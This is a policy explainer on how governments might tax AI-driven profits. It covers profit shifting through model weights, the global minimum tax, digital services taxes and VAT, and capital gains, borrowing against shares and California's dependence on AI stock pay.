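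Most of the saving depends on the price in step 1. The American tax authority can challenge that price later, but valuations of new technology vary widely. In 2010, Facebook transferred the rights to its business outside North America to an Irish affiliate and valued the main transfer at about $6 billion. The tax authority valued it at about $20 billion, and in 2025 the US Tax Court settled on a figure much closer to Facebook's.

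Model weights suit this arrangement well. They are the numbers, sometimes trillions of them, that a model learns in training, and they fit in a file. An affiliate can own the file without employing the people who made it or running the machines that use it. Outsiders can't see what the file is worth, and serving one more customer doesn't wear it out. Weights can also earn much more than they cost to produce, so the affiliate that owns them collects most of the rent.

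A data centre is hard to move on paper because it needs land, power and a grid connection, and officials can see where it is. It usually earns an ordinary return by selling computing time, and officials can estimate roughly what that time is worth from rivals' prices. Staff are even harder to move on paper because they pay income tax where they live. A company can move its engineers to a low-tax country only if they agree to go.

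International guidelines now assign much of the profit from an invention to the affiliates whose employees control its development, so an affiliate with no engineers has a weaker claim to that profit than it had in the early 2010s. The United States also encourages companies to keep their inventions at home by taxing some export income from them at a reduced rate and allowing immediate deductions only for domestic research. According to Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*, Google pays more than 80 percent of its corporate tax in the United States, although it earns less than half of its revenue there. If AI companies behave the same way, countries that buy AI services are at greater risk of losing tax revenue than the United States is.

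### How much profit moves

Profit shifting has to be estimated, because shifted profits look like any other profits in company accounts. The best-known estimate comes from *The Missing Profits of Nations*, by the economists Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman. They compared how much profit foreign-owned and local companies in each country reported per dollar of wages. Foreign-owned companies reported many times as much as local ones in low-tax countries, and slightly less in high-tax countries.

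The three economists treat the extra profit that foreign-owned companies report in low-tax countries as shifted from elsewhere. If local companies there make 50 cents of profit per dollar of wages and foreign-owned companies make $5, the economists count $4.50 per dollar of wages as shifted. They estimate that multinationals shifted 36 percent of the profits they made outside their home countries in 2015. Windfall Trust applies a similar figure to "global corporate profits," a much larger total. American multinationals shifted about twice as large a share of their foreign earnings as others did.

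Later studies found little change in this share. Wier and Zucman put it at about 37 percent in 2019, when profit shifting cost governments roughly a tenth of corporate tax revenue worldwide. The EU Tax Observatory, a research centre in Paris, estimated that companies shifted about $1 trillion, or 35 percent, in 2022. Windfall Trust cites estimates of lost revenue from $100 billion to $240 billion a year.

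The accounting scholars Jennifer Blouin and Leslie Robinson showed that official American statistics can count the same profit twice when one foreign affiliate owns another, which inflates estimates that rely on them. Comparing foreign-owned companies with local ones can also mislead, because some foreign-owned companies may be more profitable for reasons unrelated to tax, such as making patented drugs with few workers.

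AI will make this second problem worse. If companies replace staff with software, their profit per dollar of wages rises even if they move no profits abroad, so a foreign-owned company that automates faster than its local rivals would look as if it were shifting profits.

### The global minimum tax

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed, through the OECD, to make large multinationals pay at least 15 percent on their profits in every country where they operate. The rule applies to groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. It exempts some profit based on a group's payroll and physical assets in each country, so it falls mainly on profit that has little to do with local staff or buildings. If a group's effective rate in a country is below 15 percent, that country can collect the difference. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can, followed by other countries where the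 group operates.

In the example above, the low-tax country would raise its tax on the $6 billion from $300 million to about $900 million. The group's total bill would be $975 million, still $600 million less than if it had paid 25 percent on everything. The minimum tax halves the amount the group saves by shifting profits. The extra $600 million in tax goes to the low-tax country, and the country where the customers live still collects only $75 million. Low-tax countries with many such affiliates, such as Ireland, can gain revenue from a rule that other governments designed partly to discourage them.

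The United States never adopted these rules and objected to other countries using them to tax American groups. In January 2026 the countries involved agreed to a "side-by-side" arrangement that exempts groups with American parents from the two back-up rules, under which the parent's country or third countries collect the missing tax. American groups still owe any top-up tax that a low-tax country charges on profits booked there.

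The United States also taxes its companies' foreign profits under its own rules, at roughly 13 to 14 percent, but it lets them average their foreign taxes across countries. If a company pays 25 percent in Germany and nothing on an equal profit in a tax haven, its average is 12.5 percent and it owes the Treasury little more. The OECD rule would apply its 15 percent minimum to the haven profit separately.

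The OECD has estimated that the minimum tax would raise $155 billion to $190 billion a year worldwide, Windfall Trust reports. That figure is probably too high now because it predates the exemption for American groups. These companies shift the most profit, on the estimates above, and governments now rely on low-tax countries to charge them the full 15 percent.

The largest technology companies may not pay much more even where the minimum tax applies. Windfall Trust puts the worldwide effective rate of both Apple and Google at about 15.6 percent. That is already above the minimum, so the tax can raise more from them only in countries where their rate is below it.

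### Higher rates for the largest profits

Windfall Trust, a nonprofit that works on how to share the gains from AI, proposes a progressive tax on top of this system. Most countries charge nearly all companies the same or nearly the same corporate rate. Under the proposal, a company that earns $100 billion might pay 30 percent or more, while a small business might pay 20 percent. A country that did this alone would give its largest companies a strong reason to move their profits abroad, so Windfall Trust wants the rate for the largest multinationals set internationally.

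Windfall Trust's proposal would change two parts of the OECD agreement. Governments would gradually raise the 15 percent minimum tax above most countries' ordinary rates, perhaps to 25 percent. Windfall Trust roughly estimates that this would bring in at least $400 billion a year. The proposal would also expand a plan, stalled mainly by American objections, to give more of the tax on the most profitable companies to the countries where their customers are. The existing plan would reassign a quarter of profits above a 10 percent margin, and Windfall Trust would raise that share to as much as half.

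An AI company with $40 billion of revenue and $16 billion of profit has $12 billion of profit above the 10 percent margin. The stalled plan would reassign a quarter of that, or $3 billion. A country where the company earns a tenth of its revenue could then tax $300 million, or $600 million if governments reassigned half. At a 25 percent rate, it would collect $75 million or $150 million. Reassigning profit would help countries that buy AI services but host no AI developers, though Windfall Trust notes that it would not change the total amount of tax.

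The proposal has weaknesses apart from politics. Windfall Trust concedes that companies would try to split up to avoid the top rate. It defends the tax as a way to reach economic rent, but the size of a company's profit is a poor measure of rent. A $100 billion profit on $2 trillion of capital is only a 5 percent return, while a small company with an irreplaceable dataset might earn 50 percent. A higher rate on returns above a set level would better fit that aim. Politically, raising the floor to 25 percent would require the United States to accept a higher rate than it charges its own companies at home, only months after it won an exemption from the 15 percent floor.

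### Which tax reaches an offshore owner

An importing country faces the hardest case when almost all the profit from AI belongs to a company abroad. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, built a computer model of such a country, with Britain in mind. In the model, robots replace routine workers and AI replaces better-paid office workers. The robots are located in the country and earn an ordinary return. The AI earns a rent equal to about 13 percent of the country's output, which goes to the foreign owner each year as a licence fee.

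Corporate tax raises almost nothing from this economy once it has matured, because local companies deduct the licence fee and competition has removed the profits on everything else. Wossnig then compares other taxes.

| Policy | Revenue from capital, share of output | Foreign-owned share of the country's capital |
|---|---|---|
| No extra tax | 0.0 percent | 69 percent |
| 15 percent tax on income from robots | 1.5 percent | 64 percent |
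| 10 percent levy on AI revenue | 3.7 percent | 51 percent |
| 30 percent tax on the licence fee, paid out to residents | 4.0 percent | 40 percent |

The robot tax is easy to collect because robots can't leave the country while they work there, but it doesn't tax the rent. Persuading companies to build data centres at home wouldn't recover the rent either, because moving most of the AI servers abroad doesn't change the long-run results. The levy on AI revenue works because it applies to what customers pay, before any deduction. But that revenue is about 37 percent of output and includes much more than rent, so a 10 percent levy raises as much as a tax of roughly 28 percent on the rent alone.

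The last column of the table depends heavily on how the model treats trade. The foreign owner can spend its fees only on assets in the host country, so it ends up buying most of them. Wossnig says that if the owner could buy British goods instead, ownership might not shift so far. The size of the rent is also an assumption, although he reports that the ranking of the taxes holds at other sizes. Corporate tax fails partly because the model assumes the licence fee moves the whole rent abroad. Tax authorities that challenged the fee as too high might keep some of the rent in the tax base.

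When the AI's owners live in the country, the rent stays there, and the government can collect from it through ordinary taxes on shareholders and wealth. The United States is roughly in this position. An importing country has fewer choices. Tax treaties cap the tax it can collect on outgoing royalties, often at far less than the 30 percent in the simulation. Those caps don't apply to a levy on revenue, but Britain's existing levy, the digital services tax, is set at 2 percent, and the United States has objected even to that.

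## Digital services taxes: what a decade of experience shows

Britain's 2 percent levy is a digital services tax (DST), a tax on the gross revenue that large digital companies earn from users in a country. India began taxing payments for online adverts in 2016, and Britain and about 30 other countries have since adopted DSTs, according to the British campaign group TaxWatch. Their experience is the best available evidence of what happens when a country taxes a foreign technology company's sales because it can't tax the profit.

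### Why governments tax revenue

Tax treaties generally let a country tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed place of business there, such as an office or a factory. The rule goes back to 1928. An internet company can sell adverts to shops in Lyon from an office in Dublin, leaving France with no profit to tax. If the company has a French office, that office may report only a small profit, like the sales affiliate in the royalty example above.

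A DST avoids both problems because it taxes a company's revenue before the company subtracts any costs, including royalties. In *Taxing Cross-Border Services*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Hebous, Crowley and colleagues (2026) compare nine of these taxes and find that most apply only to very large groups. The taxed services are usually online advertising and marketplaces that connect buyers with sellers. France taxes a group if it earns at least €750 million worldwide from those services, including at least €25 million in France.

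A marketplace pays a digital services tax (DST) on its commission, not on the price of the goods. If a seller pays Amazon a €15 fee on a €100 kettle, a 3 percent DST comes to 45 cents. When Amazon sells its own kettle, it owes no DST on the sale.

The company also has to work out where its users are. For adverts, the user is the person who sees the advert, and the company can locate them by their internet address, phone location or profile. If a German carmaker pays an American platform for adverts that people in Spain see, Spain taxes the revenue, although neither company is Spanish. For marketplaces, the delivery address may determine where the user is. When the data is missing, some countries accept a formula, such as the country's share of the platform's users.

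The UK's digital services tax has been easier to run than it sounds. It taxes revenue, which is harder to disguise than profit. According to the government's *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025), the tax authority spent £6.3 million setting up the tax and has found no avoidance or fraud.

### What a revenue tax does to profit

The table shows a 3 percent tax on a company with €100 million of covered revenue.

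| Profit before the tax | Tax | Share of profit taken |
|---|---|---|
| €50 million | €3 million | 6 percent |
| €10 million | €3 million | 30 percent |
| €3 million | €3 million | 100 percent |
| Loss of €20 million | €3 million | The loss grows to €23 million |

Companies can usually deduct the DST from their taxable profit, but this helps only those that have a profit to tax. Britain also offers relief to services with operating margins below 2.5 percent. At that margin, the 2 percent tax takes 80 percent of the profit. Below it, the tax falls with the margin, and a service that loses money can owe nothing.

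The cost of serving each customer also affects who bears the tax. If a service costs €10 a month to provide, a company facing a 3 percent revenue tax has to charge €10.31 to cover that cost, so the tax works like a 31 cent cost increase. If the service costs almost nothing to provide, the tax adds almost nothing to that cost, so the most profitable price stays about the same and the owners bear the tax.

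A digital services tax is close to a tax on economic rent when the service is cheap to run and faces little competition, but closer to a tax on costs when the service is expensive to run. Hebous and colleagues caution that the result for cheap services may not hold where platforms compete.

### Receipts and repeals

Receipts from Britain's digital services tax rose from £380 million in 2021-22, above the forecast of £275 million, to £944 million in 2025-26, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Tech Companies Pay £944 Million in UK Digital Services Taxes* (2026). French receipts were about €700 million in 2024 and are forecast to be €881 million in 2026, according to two separate amendments in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament.

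Hebous and colleagues calculate that digital services taxes raise less than 0.1 percent of tax revenue in most countries that have them. Very few companies pay them. In the first year of the British tax, 18 groups paid it, and five of them supplied about 90 percent of the money.

In October 2026 the finance committee of France's Assemblée nationale voted to increase the digital services tax from 3 to 15 percent, which would have raised nearly €4 billion a year, according to *La taxe GAFAM pourrait passer de 3 % à 15 %* (Erculisse, 2026). The full chamber rejected the increase on 27 October (Musset, 2026, *Les géants du numérique ne seront pas davantage taxés*).

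India adopted the broadest digital services tax in 2020, a 2 percent levy on nearly all digital services and online sales by foreign companies, including small ones. A foreign marketplace owed the tax on the full price of the goods, so it owed €2 on a €100 kettle, more than four times the 45 cents it would have owed in France. Indian companies were exempt, which made the charge of discrimination hard to rebut. India abolished the 2 percent levy in August 2024 and its older advertising levy on 1 April 2025, the day before the United States announced tariffs on most of its trading partners.

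Canada passed a 3 percent digital services tax in June 2024 that applied to revenue earned since the start of 2022. President Trump broke off trade talks over it a year later, and the Canadian government dropped the tax the day before the first payments were due.

### American retaliation and the stalled OECD plan

Because of the thresholds, most of the money comes from American companies, and American governments of both parties have called the taxes discriminatory. In 2020 the United States announced 25 percent tariffs on some French goods but postponed them. In October 2021 it dropped its tariff threats against Austria, Britain, France, Italy and Spain. Those countries could keep their taxes for the time being, and companies could later offset some of the payments against what they owed under an OECD plan called Pillar One.

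Windfall Trust wants to expand Pillar One, the stalled plan for reassigning profits. Countries that joined would have to repeal their DSTs. Hebous and colleagues estimate that the plan would cover fewer than 100 corporate groups and less than 2 percent of global profits. It can take effect only if enough countries ratify a treaty, and according to TaxWatch, the US government announced in early 2025 that it would leave the agreement. Several governments had called their DSTs temporary but set no end date in law, so the taxes continued. Negotiators at the United Nations are drafting a separate agreement on cross-border services, due to go to the General Assembly in 2027.

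The United States has used trade deals to stop new DSTs. By May 2026 it had concluded nine agreements in which partners, including Indonesia, Malaysia and Argentina, promised not to impose DSTs that discriminate against American companies. Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026) reports that in June Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a DST, which would override existing trade deals. After the Supreme Court ruling on his earlier tariffs, he would need a different legal basis.

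France sells the United States tens of billions of euros of goods a year, so even a small chance of a 100 percent tariff on them could cost France more than the €881 million it expects from its digital services tax.

### Who ended up paying

Some companies said they would pass the tax on. In August 2019 Amazon told its French sellers it would raise their fees by 3 percent because of the new tax, according to Tax Notes' *Amazon Hikes Seller Fees in Wake of French Digital Tax* (2019). Google adds 2 percent to advertisers' bills for adverts in Britain and France, 3 percent in Spain and 5 percent in Austria.

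A surcharge on a bill doesn't prove that the customer bears the tax. Google sells many of its ads by auction. If a click is worth €1 to an advertiser and Google adds a 2 percent fee, the advertiser can bid 98 cents, and Google ends up with less after paying the tax.

The most careful evidence comes from *Navigating the Amazon* (Langenmayr and Muddasani, 2025). It compares Amazon's fees for storing and delivering other companies' goods in Britain, France, Italy and Spain, which introduced DSTs, with its fees in Germany, which did not, from December 2017 to February 2022. Fees rose by the full amount of the tax in France and Spain, by more than that in Britain, and by little in Italy.

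They then compared prices on Amazon, where many products are sold both by outside sellers and by Amazon itself. The tax applies to the fees outside sellers pay but not to Amazon's own sales. After the tax took effect, outside sellers' prices rose by 0.8 to 2.6 percent relative to Amazon's prices for identical products. Book prices did not move in France and Spain, where the law limits price changes on new books, which makes it more likely that the tax caused the other increases.

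The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The 2025 draft estimated that fees rose by half the tax on average, while Langenmayr and Muddasani (2026) report that they rose by roughly the full tax in most countries. The 2025 draft also estimated that shoppers in Britain, France and Spain paid between 1.1 and 2.7 times what Amazon owed in tax. Langenmayr and Muddasani suggest that sellers rounded prices up and that Amazon raised other fees too. Because Germany is the only country in the comparison without a DST, anything unusual about German fees would also distort the results.

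Tsai (2021), in *Incidence of Platform Fees*, studied two ordinary increases in Amazon's fees and found that sellers passed only about 45 percent on to consumers. It therefore remains unclear how sellers and shoppers split the cost, but neither study gives much reason to think Amazon bore most of it. Britain's tax may have helped Amazon as a retailer, because it raised costs for the independent sellers who compete with Amazon on its site.

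Trade data also suggest that customers bear some of the tax. Hebous and colleagues compared imports of digital services with imports of other services, before and after countries adopted DSTs, and found that digital imports fell. If foreign companies had absorbed the tax, it would have given customers no reason to buy less. The data can't show how much of the tax customers paid.

### Whether these taxes would reach AI

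AI companies earn money from users mainly by selling chatbot subscriptions, charging businesses for access, and showing adverts. Governments wrote most DST laws with search engines, social networks and online shops in mind. On a plain reading of their scope, these laws would apply to AI as follows.

| Country | Adverts in a chatbot | Chatbot subscription | Access sold to businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
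| Britain | Only if the chatbot counts as a search engine | Only if the chatbot counts as a search engine | No |
| Austria, France, Italy, Spain | Yes, if targeted | No | No |
| Türkiye | Yes, if targeted | Possibly | Possibly |
| Nepal | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Türkiye taxes certain cloud services, which might include AI, but it will halve its rate to 2.5 percent in January 2027. Nepal taxes all digital services from foreign suppliers, as India did until it repealed its levy. So the remaining taxes in the largest markets mostly exclude the AI services that could replace office workers.

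The thresholds narrow the tax further. France counts only revenue from covered services toward its thresholds, so an AI company with €20 billion in subscription revenue and €700 million from chatbot adverts would owe nothing under the French tax.

A government could extend its DST to AI services, but it would then have to locate the users. A chatbot subscriber can be located by billing address. This is harder for a multinational bank, which can buy access through its Irish affiliate and use it in Paris. DSTs that cover cloud computing generally go by the location of the paying customer, so Ireland would get the revenue.

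The best argument for extending DSTs to AI is that they collect from companies with no profits. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that the leading AI developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, are unprofitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax in the United States. The global minimum tax and Pillar One would also raise little from them, because both apply to profits. A 3 percent DST on €1 billion of sales would raise €30 million in the same year.

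But AI is expensive to run, because every question a customer asks uses chips and electricity. A revenue tax raises the price a company needs to charge to cover those costs, so an AI company has more reason than a search engine to pass the tax on. If competition keeps prices close to cost, customers will bear nearly all of the tax.

The revenue would also be small compared with the taxes on pay it might have to replace. In the example of the American job that cost $100,000, the Treasury collected $25,800. If an employer pays $60,000 a year for an AI system to do that job, a 3 percent tax on the AI company's revenue raises $1,800. The tax would need a rate of 43 percent to replace the $25,800.

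### Charging VAT instead

Since customers seem to bear much of these taxes, Hebous and colleagues would prefer that governments charge VAT on imported digital services. VAT applies where the customer is. More than 60 countries now require foreign sellers to register and charge it on digital services or cheap imported goods. When the customer is a business, it reports the VAT itself and normally deducts the same amount.

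On a €100 chatbot subscription, a 20 percent VAT raises €20 and a 3 percent DST raises €3. On €100 of AI access sold to a factory, VAT raises nothing at that stage, because the factory deducts it. A DST adds €3 to the factory's costs, and if the factory makes parts for another company, that cost carries through to the price of the parts.

Hebous and colleagues estimate that fully effective VAT on all digital services, domestic and imported, could supply up to 12 percent of tax revenue in advanced economies. This is an upper bound, and governments already collect some of it. VAT treats domestic and foreign sellers alike, so it is harder to call discriminatory, although Trump has complained about VAT too.

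Banks, hospitals and schools are usually exempt from charging VAT on much of what they provide, so they can't recover the VAT on what they buy. This matters more as AI spreads, because they pay VAT on AI services but not on wages. A hospital that spends €60,000 on an AI service would pay another €12,000 in VAT at a 20% rate. In these sectors, VAT already works as a modest tax on replacing staff with bought-in AI.

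Governments could also charge tariffs on software and other digital imports. An agreement among World Trade Organization members had barred this since 1998, but it lapsed in March 2026. No country has yet introduced such a tariff. Estimates of what these tariffs could raise range from 0.01 to 0.33 percent of government revenue. Businesses couldn't deduct them as they can VAT.

VAT does not tax the foreign company's profit, however, and it collects nothing from people who use a chatbot for free. If advertisers fund the chatbot, they deduct the VAT on their ads. A DST would tax the advertising revenue in the country where the users are. The legal scholar Wei Cui argues similarly in *The Digital Services Tax* that a platform earns rent from its users in a particular place, and that place has a claim to tax it. This argument fits an ad-funded chatbot but is weaker for AI access sold to businesses,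 because the model would work just as well if the country had no other users.

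## Capital gains: AI value that appears in share prices

An AI company can make its owners rich years before it has a profit to tax. A share is a claim on the company's future profits, so its price rises as soon as investors expect larger profits.

Investors pay less for profits that are further in the future. If they require a return of 8 percent, $108 a year from now is worth $100 today. Suppose they expect an AI company to earn nothing for five years and then $10 billion a year, after corporate tax, forever. At 8 percent, the company is worth about $85 billion today. If it releases a much better model and investors double their profit forecast, its owners gain about another $85 billion within days, while the company still owes no corporate tax for five years.

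Prices can fall just as quickly. If investors decided that AI was a riskier business and wanted a 10 percent return, the company would be worth $62 billion, or 27 percent less, even if profit forecasts stayed the same. AI also lowers some share prices directly. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that automated coding has contributed to lower revenue at some software companies, and investors have sold their shares. A government that taxes gains on shares is collecting revenue based on forecasts, some of which will be wrong.

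### Waiting to sell, or never selling

Shareholders owe no tax on a gain until they sell, a rule known as realisation. This makes waiting valuable, because the unpaid tax stays invested and earns a return. The table shows $1 million of shares growing by 7 percent a year for 30 years, with the gain taxable at the top federal rate of 23.8 percent.

| When the owner pays tax on the gain | Value after 30 years | Effective tax rate on each year's growth |
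|---|---|---|
| Every year | $4.75 million | 23.8 percent |
| Once, on selling after 30 years | $6.04 million | 11.8 percent |
| Never, because the owner dies with the shares | $7.61 million | 0 percent |

The last row follows from a rule called the step-up in basis. When heirs sell inherited shares, the law treats them as having paid the market price on the day the owner died, so nobody ever owes income tax on the shares' growth during the owner's lifetime. The United States also has an estate tax, which takes 40 percent of what a person leaves above $15 million. But it applies whether or not the assets have gained value, and wealthy families use trusts to reduce it.

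### Borrowing instead of selling

Owners who want cash can borrow against their shares. Suppose a founder paid almost nothing for their shares and wants $20 million to spend. For simplicity, assume the shares grow in value by 6 percent a year and the bank charges 6 percent interest.

1. To end up with $20 million by selling, the founder would have to sell $26.2 million of shares and pay $6.2 million in federal tax.
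2. The founder instead borrows $20 million and pledges shares as security. A loan is not income, because the borrower has to repay it, so no tax is due.
3. The interest builds up. After 20 years the founder owes the bank $64.1 million, and the $26.2 million of unsold shares has grown to $84.2 million.
4. The founder dies. The heirs sell $64.1 million of shares to repay the bank and owe no tax on the gain.
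5. The heirs keep the other $20 million, which is the $6.2 million of unpaid tax plus 20 years of growth. Estate tax may take part of it.

If the shares fall far enough, the bank can demand its money back, and the founder then has to sell at a low price and pay the tax after all. The founder only needs to borrow for spending, so someone with $10 billion of shares who spends little can avoid tax on nearly all of the gain without borrowing.

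How much income escapes in these ways varies among the rich. Dynan and colleagues quote the legal scholar Zachary Liscow, who finds that existing taxes apply to about 60 percent of the income of the top 0.1 percent, even when that income includes unsold gains. They also cite an estimate by Boll, Saez and Zucman that California's billionaires paid 0.2 percent of their wealth a year in individual income tax from 2023 to 2025. If that wealth grew by 7 percent a year, the tax took about 3 percent of the growth. The two findings are compatible because the top 0.1 percent includes many executives and business owners with large taxable incomes, while a billionaire's income comes mostly from the rising value of one company.

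### Where a 9 percent rate comes from

To project how federal debt would change if AI's gains went to capital, Dynan and colleagues applied a single effective tax rate of 9 percent to the capital gains of the top fifth of households. Those households pay 25.9 percent of their income in all federal taxes. They divided that rate by three, as a rough adjustment for deferral and the step-up at death, and rounded the resulting 8.6 percent to 9.

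The one-third figure is a judgement, but the table above suggests it is reasonable. Waiting thirty years to sell cuts the top rate to about 12 percent, and if owners also kept a quarter of their shares until they died, the average would be about 9 percent. But owners who sell after ten years pay about 19 percent, so the estimate would be too low if AI's gains went mainly to people who trade often.

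Doubling the fraction to two thirds would raise the rate on gains to 17 percent. The combined tax on AI rents, including the 21 percent corporate rate, would rise only from 28 to about 35 percent, because companies pay most of it.

### Stock pay is different

Employees of AI companies also gain from rising share prices, but much of their gain counts as wages. Many receive restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that vest, or are handed over, in instalments if the employee stays. According to California's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the legislature on the budget, the units count as ordinary income on the day they vest, valued at that day's share price. The employer usually sells some of the shares at once and sends the proceeds to the tax authorities.

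Suppose an engineer receives 1,000 restricted stock units when the shares trade at $100, and they vest when the price is $400. The engineer has $400,000 of taxable pay and owes up to $148,000 in federal income tax that year. Only growth after vesting is a capital gain for the engineer. A founder whose shares gain $400,000 owes no tax on the gain until selling them. The employer can deduct the engineer's $400,000, which saves it up to $84,000 in corporate tax, so the Treasury's net gain may be only $64,000 plus payroll tax.

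At a private company, the timing of the tax depends on the contract. Double-trigger units vest only after the employee has served long enough and the company has listed its shares or been sold, so they can produce a very large tax bill on the day of a listing. Single-trigger units vest with time alone, so by then employees have already paid tax on them, often when the shares were worth much less.

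### California's boom

California is the best place to see how much tax a government can collect when AI raises share prices. It taxes capital gains at the same rates as wages, up to 13.3 percent, and many founders, investors and employees of the leading AI companies live there.

Employers withhold about 70 percent of California's income tax from pay. Stock pay at some of the biggest technology companies supplied a little over 6 percent of this withholding in about 2022 and 10 percent in 2025, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California tax revenue getting a boost from AI boom*. By late 2026, stock pay at ten large companies supplied 13 percent, or roughly $14 billion a year, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *California Economy and Taxes* (2026). Stock pay accounted for nearly 40 percent of withholding growth in 2026.

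Revenue has grown much faster than employment. In late 2025, the number of jobs in California was roughly flat and total pay was rising by about 2 percent a year. Yet withholding on everything other than this stock pay was growing by about 8 percent. The Legislative Analyst's Office could not identify the cause but suspected the stock market.

The State of California's *Revenue Estimates* (2026) puts residents' realised capital gains at $287 billion in 2025, more than double the $131 billion of 2023 and second only to the $349 billion of 2021. At a state tax rate of about 10 percent, a rough guess at the average for high earners, these gains would bring in about $29 billion. Together with the tax on stock pay, that would be roughly a quarter of California's income tax. The gains include sales of property and of companies unrelated to AI, but the state attributes much of the rise in share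 prices to the AI boom.

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. California's Legislative Analyst's Office estimates that withholding on stock pay from the listing came to about $1 billion that month, which it counts as a one-time gain. The state withholds 10.23 percent from stock options and bonuses, according to Public.Law's *Revenue and Taxation Code section 18663*, so $1 billion implies about $10 billion of taxable pay.

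That looks small beside the wealth the listing created. Newsroom America's *L.A. Times Columnist Warns Anthropic IPO Marks New Era of AI Risk* (2026) relays an estimate that nearly 600 employees made more than $100 million each, for a total of at least around $60 billion. The estimate comes from a newspaper column and may be well off. If it is roughly right, no more than about a sixth of that gain appeared as taxable pay in November.

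The rest has not necessarily escaped tax. Some employees paid tax in earlier years, some live in other states, and others hold shares or unexercised options that will be taxed later. The state government had expected some of this, and in May it left the AI listings out of its forecast, partly because more private companies now let employees sell shares before a listing. Stanciuc (2026), in *California expected a tax bonanza from AI IPOs*, argues that single-trigger units and loans against shares might also make the windfall disappointing. Facebook was much smaller than these AI companies when it listed in 2012, and California collected $1.3 billion from that listing.

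### The crash scenario

The same dependence makes California's budget fragile. Capital gains reached 8 percent of residents' personal income in 2025, a level seen in 30 years only during the dot-com boom, the housing bubble and the pandemic surge. After each, markets fell by at least 20 percent and gains dropped sharply. The State of California estimates that another fall of more than 20 percent during 2026 would have cost it $15 billion to $20 billion, even without a recession.

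Market falls reduce revenue for years. Employees whose units vest at a lower price have less income to tax. Investors who sell at a loss can deduct the loss from later gains, so a recovery in share prices brings in little revenue at first. Past major downturns have cut revenue by 30 percent for three years, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026).

The Legislative Analyst's Office says in its November outlook, *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026), that the boom appears to be a speculative bubble. It deliberately set its revenue forecast below what recent tax collections suggest, and it projects a $2 billion deficit for 2027-28. It also modelled a market that peaks at the end of 2026 and crashes during 2027, which would push annual deficits above $30 billion, more than the state's reserves and borrowing could cover.

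*Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (Yu, 2026) reports a projected 2028-29 deficit of $15 billion in the main forecast and $35 billion after a crash. Estimates depend on the assumed severity of the crash, and in May the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) warned that a repeat of the dot-com bust could create a $100 billion budget shortfall. In November, voters protected part of the tax base by passing Proposition 3, which made the higher income tax rates on top earners permanent, but those rates are the reason the budget is tied to the stock market.

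### How far California's experience applies elsewhere

California's receipts count against the strongest version of the claim that AI value escapes tax. The state's ordinary income tax has raised billions of dollars from AI profits that companies have yet to earn. But the tax covers only what employees receive and what shareholders gain by selling. The state's five most valuable technology companies were worth $15 trillion in late 2025, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office. A 10 percent rise in their value is $1.5 trillion, about five times the capital gains all Californians realised that year. Most of the companies' shareholders live outside California, and most did not sell.

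Few other governments could copy these results. Texas has large AI data centres but no personal income tax, so it would collect nothing from the same employees or shareholders. France and Britain tax high pay heavily but host far fewer senior AI staff. An importing country can tax its own residents when they sell shares in American AI companies, but they hold many of these shares through pension funds that pay no tax on gains.

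The US federal government taxes stock pay at a top rate nearly three times California's, but it taxes long-held gains more lightly than pay. It also taxes its citizens wherever they live, so a founder who moves from San Francisco to Austin leaves California's tax base but not the federal one. Foreigners who own shares in American companies generally owe no US tax on their gains.

### Changing when gains become taxable

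Gordon and Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that better taxation of capital income would do more for the federal budget than a special tax on AI. Raising the capital gains rate is the simplest option, but under current rules it gives owners another reason to hold their shares until they die. It works better if the government also changes when the tax is due.

A government could tax gains every year, whether or not the owner sells. The United States already taxes some futures contracts this way. A founder whose shares rose by $1 billion would owe $238 million at today's top rate. Critics reply that the founder may not have the cash, and that private companies are hard to value. To address this, the government could limit the yearly tax to very rich people and publicly traded shares, and tax private holdings at sale, with interest for the delay. California's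 experience suggests that a crash would be a harder problem, because the government would owe refunds or have to let owners carry forward huge losses just as its other revenue was falling. Spreading each year's bill over several years would reduce the swings in revenue but not remove them. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court also left open whether Congress can tax a gain before the owner has realised it.

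Taxing gains at death is less ambitious, and Canada has done it since 1972 by treating death as a sale. Opponents say heirs would have to sell family farms and businesses to pay the bill, and that nobody can find out what a grandparent paid for shares decades ago. An exemption for smaller gains and payment by instalments would deal with most such cases, and a founder's original cost is close to zero anyway. For AI the greater drawback is delay, since many founders are in their forties or younger. Some revenue would come sooner, though, because owners would have less reason to put off selling. Liscow, quoted by Dynan and colleagues, favours ending the step-up and raising income and corporate tax rates because this would not involve "untested constitutional theories" or complex valuations.

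A tax on borrowing would treat a large loan against shares as a sale. The founder who borrowed $20 million would owe $4.8 million immediately and get a credit against the tax on any later sale. A threshold of several million dollars would exclude nearly all families who remortgage a house. A founder could try to borrow without formally pledging any shares, so the rule would have to count all of a rich person's borrowing. Even a rule with no loopholes would raise money only from owners who want to spend more than they earn.

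Wealth taxes apply to everything a person owns, including gains that built up long ago. They take a smaller share of income when returns are higher. A 1 percent yearly tax takes a seventh of a 7 percent return on shares, but only a twentieth of a 20 percent return. It therefore falls more heavily on normal returns than on economic rent, the opposite of what economists usually want from a tax on AI. Supporters answer that the tax raises money from fortunes on which the income tax collects almost nothing. A federal wealth tax might be unconstitutional, so the campaign for wealth taxes has moved to the states.

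A health workers' union in California proposed a one-time tax of 5 percent on billionaires' wealth, payable over five years. The Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, reported in June that the initiative had enough signatures to qualify for the November 2026 ballot. The center's *AI Wealth, Family Credits, And Billionaire Taxes* reports that the union offered to accept 2 percent if Governor Gavin Newsom supported the tax. Newsom remained opposed, arguing that a tax in one state would drive entrepreneurs away.

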